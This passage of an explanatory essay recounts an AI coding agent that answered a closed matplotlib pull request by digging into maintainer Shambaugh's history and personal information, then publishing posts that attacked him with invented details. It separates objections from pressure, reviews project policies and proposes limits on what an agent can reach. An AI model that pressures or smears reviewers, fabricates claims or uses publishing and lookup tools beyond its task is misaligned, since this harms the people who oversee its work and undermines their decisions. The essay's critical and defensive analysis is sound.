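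Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In its post, the agent accused him of insecurity and of protecting a "little fiefdom". In a second post, it listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned. Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to do this, but he wrote that before its operator came forward.

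The agent had an arguable point. It had submitted a performance optimisation, and it complained that the pull request was closed even though nobody had found a fault in the code. Someone could fairly argue that matplotlib should judge code on its merits, and could raise this with the project, which can change its policy. Shambaugh's supposed insecurity is irrelevant to that argument, since any other maintainer applying the policy would have closed the same pull request.

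This suggests a way to tell an objection from pressure. An objection gives a reason to think that a comment or decision is wrong, and the reason would still apply if someone else had made it. Pressure makes the decision unpleasant to keep, whether or not it is right. "Line 2 already returns null" is an objection to comment A. "You have blocked three of my changes this week" is pressure, and so is threatening to tell the reviewer's manager, although openly asking a manager to decide is ordinary escalation. Publicly criticizing a policy can also be legitimate, but searching through one maintainer's history for something embarrassing is not.

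People who cross this line risk their reputation with everyone who reads the thread, but the agent had little reputation to lose. The day matplotlib closed its first pull request, the agent opened one to another Python project, SymPy, where contributors recognised the account a day later. One of them observed that SymPy's policy assumed a responsible person behind every contribution, whereas "in the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment to close that gap, but the pull request for it was closed without being merged. matplotlib's policy goes further and provides for banning offenders and reporting them to GitHub.

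A team can prevent the worst of this by limiting what its author agent can reach. The agent needs to write to the review thread and the escalation queue, but it doesn't need to publish web pages or look up the people who review its code. The orchestrator can also return any reply that discusses the reviewer instead of the change and ask the agent to rewrite it.
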